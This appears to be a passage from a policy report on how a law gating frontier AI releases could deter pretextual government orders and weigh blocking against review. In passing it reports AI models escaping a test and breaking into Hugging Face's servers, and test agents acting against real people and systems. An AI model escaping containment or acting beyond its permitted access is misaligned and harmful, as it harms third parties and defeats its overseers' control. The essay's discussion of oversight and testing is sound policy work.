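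The third refusal matters most for pretext, because a company that doesn't know which power officials are using can't tell whether they have exceeded it. Protect Democracy argued in its complaint that "[c]ourts cannot review action they cannot identify." A lawyer's advice about a statute can be confidential, but the name of the statute is not advice.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own records request, argued that the agencies involved have no executive privilege. But in the car case, Judge Nichols held that an agency can invoke the president's privilege when it withholds records, which suggests otherwise. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records. Twelve weeks after its request, the group had received a list of documents but not the documents themselves.

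### What to publish, and when

Requests and lawsuits are too slow, so a gate law should make publication automatic. Six kinds of record would cover most of the abuses.

| What the ministry publishes | When | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| The test method, the limit and any change to them | At least 60 days before they apply | Setting the limit after seeing a score |
| Each order, with its legal authority, the scores, the testers' own report and the conditions for lifting it | The order on the day it takes effect, the rest within seven days | Inventing a danger, or changing the reason later |
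| The comparable models on sale, and why the ministry hasn't blocked them | Within the same seven days | Selective application |
| Contacts about the decision with the developer, its rivals, the White House and other politicians | Within the same seven days, then every two weeks | Leverage, and favors for rivals |
| Each decision not to act on a model over the limit | Within 30 days | Clearing a friend's model |
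| How each order ended, with scores from before and after | Within 14 days of its end | Trading an order for a concession |

The FRONTIER Act covers part of the second and last rows, but the public might never see a provisional order. Protect Democracy notes that two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and anyone who knew of an unpublished order against one of them could profit from it.

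Decisions not to act are the hardest to publish safely. If the ministry announced that Birch's model breaks into nine networks and is still on sale, criminals would know which model to buy. The ministry could inform Congress at once and the public after 30 days, which would give Birch time to improve its filters. Section 232 similarly requires the president to tell Congress why he has "refused to take action". The duty to report also needs a firm date. Thompson Hine (2021) reports that the department did not publish its findings on electrical transformers until July 2021, and that Trump had let his own deadline for acting on them pass.

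The last row would have exposed the deal made over lunch, because Alder's model would have had the same score before and after the order. For the June shutdown, it would have shown whether Anthropic's new filters made a difference.

Two weeks is enough time for a government to explain honestly why an order ended, which is a much smaller job than reconstructing a security breach. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page reconstruction. The same day, two research groups it had invited in, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts.

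### What can stay secret, and who checks

The ministry has good reason to hide the exact wording of a jailbreak, unpatched software flaws, the test networks still in use, and the people or intercepts behind an intelligence report. It has no comparable reason to hide that an order exists, which model and legal power it involves, what kind of danger officials fear, or how the model scored.

Most technical details also need to stay secret for only a limited time. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Each redaction in an order could likewise have a stated reason and an end date, and officials would have to justify any extension.

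Someone outside the ministry has to check these claims. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency must justify secrecy, and a judge decides afresh and can read the documents in private. In practice, judges rarely overrule officials on classified material. The car case shows a further limit. Judge Nichols read the whole report but asked only whether it qualified for the privilege, not whether secrecy served any purpose beyond sparing officials embarrassment.

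A gate law could have two or three people with security clearances check whether the blacked-out parts of an order contain anything besides the permitted secrets. They would come from the same kind of pool that would let a developer's lawyers see secret evidence, and they would read the full order and announce their finding within a week. A panel of officials from several agencies already hears appeals over classification and has often released material that an agency wanted to keep secret. But its members work for the president, and an appeal can take years.

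### Congress, inspectors general and staff

Congress can review material that the government withholds from the public. In 2019, when Congress ordered the car report published, it also provided for members and staff with clearances to read any classified parts. A gate law should require the government to send the relevant committees the full text of every order, and of every decision not to act, within three days.

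In 2017 the Justice Department advised that members of Congress who don't speak for a committee have no authority to demand information from agencies. The law should therefore name the senior member of each party on those committees as recipients of the report, or a chairman from the president's party could receive it and do nothing with it. The law should also list questions that the ministry has to answer, since Hegseth didn't adequately explain in his six identical letters on Anthropic what alternatives he had considered.

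Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, can read internal email without suing. The one at Commerce found the unrecorded meetings about steel tariffs. But Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later held that he had broken the law, which requires 30 days' notice and specific reasons, but did not reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress, so it is a safer choice to audit the ministry's decisions, including its clearances, every year. Its audits would be too slow to rescue a particular model, since its report on Plan B came about 18 months after the refusal.

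Testers are the people most likely to know about interference, and they should be able to speak up about it without giving up their careers. In the Plan B case, Susan Wood, who ran the FDA's office of women's health, resigned in August 2005 to protest the delay.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees who report lawbreaking, an abuse of authority or a specific danger to the public. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the agency must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, a heavier burden than the government had in Anthropic's retaliation case. But the act excludes the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models are "covered" under the June executive order. NSA staff have separate protections, which the executive branch enforces itself. As a result, the officials best placed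 to notice someone moving the secret threshold to benefit a friend's model have some of the weakest protection.

A gate law should protect everyone who works on a decision, whichever agency employs them. They should be able to take classified details to the committees and the Government Accountability Office, and to sue over reprisals in an ordinary court. If an order is already before a judge, the complaint should go to that judge as well. The law should also cover the developer's employees. After the lunch, Alder's managers want to keep the deal quiet as much as the official does, and the only person willing to report it may be a junior lawyer at Alder.

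### The careful official

A minister who prepares well can satisfy all of these duties by posting nothing online, speaking to the chief tester only in person, waiting until Alder's model actually exceeds the limit, and signing a well-argued order with an accurate list of comparable models.

Publication can lead officials to keep their real reasons off paper. American courts protect internal deliberations partly on the theory that officials won't speak candidly if any remark could become front-page news. Publishing every email would probably lead officials to hold sensitive conversations by phone instead. It is better to publish decisions, test results and outside contacts, and let judges and auditors examine internal debate when they have a reason to.

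Even a clean record constrains the minister. If an order blocks Alder for breaking into seven networks in a test, it commits the ministry to blocking Birch for the same score. The minister can avoid this by choosing a reason that fits only Alder, such as a weakness to jailbreaks written in Portuguese, but an oddly narrow reason attracts attention.

The commitment matters only if the ministry has to decide another case soon. If the minister just wanted to keep Alder off the market for the three months before Birch's launch, one clean record would be enough.

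## What the safeguards cost when the danger is real

The rules that would hinder that minister also slow down an honest one. Suppose Alder's new model really can shut down hospitals. Before blocking it, the ministry may have to warn Alder, wait for an independent tester, list the comparable models and show a judge its evidence. Each step takes days, and if the model is already on sale, criminals can use it in the meantime. If Alder publishes the weights before the process ends, the ministry can win in court and still be unable to withdraw the model, because other people will already have copies.

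### Block first or review first?

A simple calculation shows roughly when it is worth blocking a model before anyone has reviewed the decision. Every figure in it is invented for illustration. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the share of blocking orders that are unjustified.
- *C* is the daily cost of a wrongful block.
- *T* is the number of days an order lasts.
- *H* is the daily harm from a dangerous model that is on sale.
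- *R* is the number of days a review takes.

If the ministry blocks first, the public pays for the mistaken orders, which cost *p·C·T* on average. If it reviews first, the public pays for the dangerous models that stay on sale during the review, which cost (1 − *p*)·*H·R*. Blocking first is cheaper when

*p·C·T* < (1 − *p*)·*H·R*

Suppose 30% of orders are unjustified, a wrongful block costs $20 million a day, a dangerous model does $50 million of harm a day, and a review takes 10 days. (In the earlier example, Alder's lost sales alone were about $14 million a day, and its customers lose something too.) Blocking first with a 45-day order, the longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, then has an expected cost of 0.3 × $20 million × 45 = $270 million. Reviewing first has an expected cost of 0.7 × $50 million × 10 = $350 million. A 90-day order has an expected cost of $540 million,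 so it is worse than reviewing first. The two approaches cost the same when the order lasts about 58 days.

A better option than either is for the ministry to block the model at once and run the ten-day review while the order is in force. A mistaken order then ends on day 10, which brings the average cost down to $60 million, and no dangerous model is on sale during the review. With these figures, this beats reviewing first unless more than 71% of orders are unjustified. Alder's protections therefore cost the public least when they start as soon as an order takes effect and finish quickly. A duty to go to court within 14 days works this way, unlike a duty to complete a hearing before acting.

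This argument covers only models that the ministry has singled out. An approval rule holds back every model, and most of them are probably safe. If one frontier model in 20 is dangerous, holding them all costs an average of $19 million per model per day and prevents an average of $2.5 million of harm. The benefits would exceed the costs only if a dangerous model did more than $380 million of harm a day, or if the review took place before the model was ready to sell. Early review is practical, since OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month before its limited launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

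### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows *p*. The American record for 2026 consists of one letter and one request, and outsiders can't say whether either was justified. With the other figures unchanged, a 45-day order stops being worthwhile once more than 36% of orders are unjustified, and a 90-day order once more than 22% are. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the true share is above or below these thresholds.

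The share of bad orders, *p*, also depends on the rules. Officials with a grudge will block models more often if they never have to defend the decision. If *p* rose from 30% to 50%, a 45-day order would cost $450 million and reviewing first only $250 million, reversing the result at 30%. Safeguards that discourage bad orders therefore offset some of the cost of the delay they cause.

The calculation treats the order as justified if Alder's model is dangerous, even if the minister would have spared Birch in the same situation, which would make the order pretextual. It also leaves out what a company concedes privately to avoid an order, and the harm from later decisions it makes out of fear.

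A block can hurt a company even after the government lifts it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modeled how the June shutdown affected Anthropic's plans to sell shares. When the government lifted the restrictions, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It judged that lifting them undid only half to three-quarters of the damage to the pessimistic estimate, because the government could impose restrictions again. This is one forecaster's estimate, but the reasoning is sound.

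Blocking a model that is good at hacking also takes it away from defenders. OpenAI complained that the government's process kept its best tools from "cyber defenders", among others. It also said GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. Within a month, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, so the company's confidence was at least premature.

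Averages are misleading when the harm could be enormous. An average loss of $50 million a day could mean frequent small ransomware attacks, or a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of a $50 billion disaster. Most people would pay more than $50 million a day to avoid the risk of such a disaster, which no court can undo.

The comparison is even more lopsided if Alder publishes a dangerous model's weights, because the harm doesn't stop when the review ends. Suppose it lasts six months, until other open models are just as capable and Alder's adds no further harm. Reviewing first then costs $6.3 billion instead of $350 million, and a 45-day block is cheaper unless about nine in ten orders are unjustified. A gate law should therefore let the ministry hold back weights on thinner evidence than it needs to switch off a model that runs on Alder's own servers.

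### How quickly things go wrong

Officials may have very little time. The June letter came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so a ten-day review starting on release day would have ended a week after the letter. In the British tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took about five hours.

A release gate would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. The pause power that Just Security proposed would apply only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover development and internal use as well.

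The ministry can't act on an incident it hasn't heard about. Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, a developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified on that ground. The FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, but complains that the government would "still only act on large events". That limit is a drawback of a narrow emergency power, but it also protects Alder from a minister who would treat every mishap as an emergency.

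### How long a review takes

Ten days is probably optimistic. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to look for weaknesses in GPT-5.6, and still planned two more weeks of human testing before launch.

CAISI, which would do the government's testing, has far less to spend. IFP, a Washington think tank, assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computers. IFP estimates that a limited version of CAISI would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, but it wrote that request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out.

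Other estimates are higher. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on AI testing to match the share of the government budget that Britain spends on it. Even the fully equipped version would cost only $69 million a year more than CAISI gets now. Under the invented figures above, each day of review saved on a blocked model is worth $6 million, so that version would pay for itself by saving about 12 days a year across all orders.

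More money would not fix everything. Khan thinks expert staff are scarcer than computing power, and that CAISI will have to hire people who have worked at the leading labs. Hiring them creates a risk of favoritism, since a tester who used to work at Birch may hope to go back. Khan recommends recusal rules and a waiting period before testers can return to industry.

CAISI's independence also looks weak. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI was tiny, had no permanent leader and no longer published its research, and that its staff were answering to the White House. The America First Policy Institute had asked Congress to protect CAISI's work from "political turnover". Without that protection, a larger budget would let a hostile White House direct a more capable tester.

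Testing can also stop suddenly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents acted against real people and systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that AISI could resume most of its work after tightening the agents' internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. AISI was right to stop, but if a gate had depended on that one team, any strong model finished during the pause would have gone without its most important test.

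### When the deadline passes

A gate law therefore has to specify what happens when the testers run out of time. OpenAI's June proposal would let the developer deploy the model without penalty. Khan objects that the government would then do the least checking when several strong models arrived at once, but credits the proposal for not putting "a single government censor" between a company and its customers.

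Even if CAISI finished on time, the developer would only have to publish the findings and its response, and could later face liability for severe harm. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for a catastrophe, which a later lawsuit can't undo. The blogger thezvi notes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, that nobody knows what should happen if the tests find a model too dangerous to release.

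Sexton finds even the FRONTIER Act too weak, because nobody would have to decide before a release whether to block the model. Anthropic's framework does include a power to block, but one of its optional safeguards would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment of the risk. That would stop a minister from inventing a danger, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if the evaluator missed something that an outsider found after release, as happened with Fable 5.

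Either default can serve a dishonest official, who only has to keep the testers short of staff or time.

| If the deadline passes | What a dishonest official can do | What goes wrong without any dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| The model is free to go on sale | Leave Birch's dangerous model untested until the clock runs out | A busy tester lets a dangerous model through |
| The model stays blocked | Leave Alder's safe model untested for months | A busy tester keeps useful models off the market |
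| The block continues for one short extension, with written reasons | Gain a week or two | Both problems remain, but they are smaller |

Khan suggests the extension. It works best if a judge or somebody else outside the ministry grants it, and if the law allows only one for a model on the developer's own servers, since the developer can still switch that model off if the testers find a danger after it goes on sale. For published weights, the default should be to keep holding the model, with a judge checking every two weeks that the testers are working on it. That would put a heavy burden on developers who publish their models, and the law would need to limit it to models much more capable than any that people can already download.

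Developers can also abuse a deadline. If Alder expects automatic release at the deadline, it can answer the testers' questions slowly or submit four models in the same week. The clock should stop while the testers wait for Alder to respond, but only for requests that the published test method allows. Otherwise the ministry could stop the clock at will by asking another question.

### Letting some customers in first

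Officials can also let a limited group use a strong model before everyone else. Sexton wants the defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first, so that they can fix their systems before criminals can use the model. The July bill text from Rep. Trahan's office would permit this, because an emergency order could apply to particular people, uses or means of access instead of the whole model.

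Tiered access makes a delay cheaper. If the early customers preserve 40% of a model's value, the cost of a wrongful block falls from $20 million a day to $12 million, and the break-even point in the calculation moves from 58 days to 97. Officials may then be willing to hold a model back for much longer. Leaks also become more likely as the group with access grows. Anthropic ran its own tiered release in the spring, giving Mythos Preview to a handful of infrastructure companies with $100 million in support, and Just Security cites reports that unauthorized users soon gained access.

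Companies don't always give access to the right people. IFP found that the agency responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release. That is a good argument for giving officials some say in who gets it.

Officials with a say in who gets access can pick favorites. In June, the government approved each of the roughly 20 companies that got GPT-5.6 first. OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch but not to need approval for every customer. According to Fortune, OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on the same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies. OpenAI did not disclose its first customers.

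The June executive order makes the practice more permanent by letting developers work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that nobody has defined the criteria, and that companies that compete by adopting new tools early have a lot to lose. Londono, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, warned that such arrangements could be weaponized.

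This kind of favoritism would be much harder to notice than a blocked model. A list of approved users gives officials power over thousands of banks, hospitals and software companies, while a gate gives them power over about five developers. A bank that gets a strong hacking model six weeks late may never learn why. When the restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended, a White House official told Axios that the administration had not given OpenAI any clearance because OpenAI didn't need one. If there was officially no decision, customers who were denied access had nothing to appeal.

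A gate law could reduce this risk by having officials choose categories of customers instead of individual ones. The ministry would publish a rule such as "operators of hospitals, power grids and water systems, and the maintainers of widely used software", and the developer would admit anyone who fit the rule and could keep the model secure. Officials could reject a particular applicant only in writing and for a security reason. If there were too few places, the developer would draw lots. The restriction should end for everyone on a fixed date, because the favored customers would otherwise have a strong reason to lobby for keeping it.
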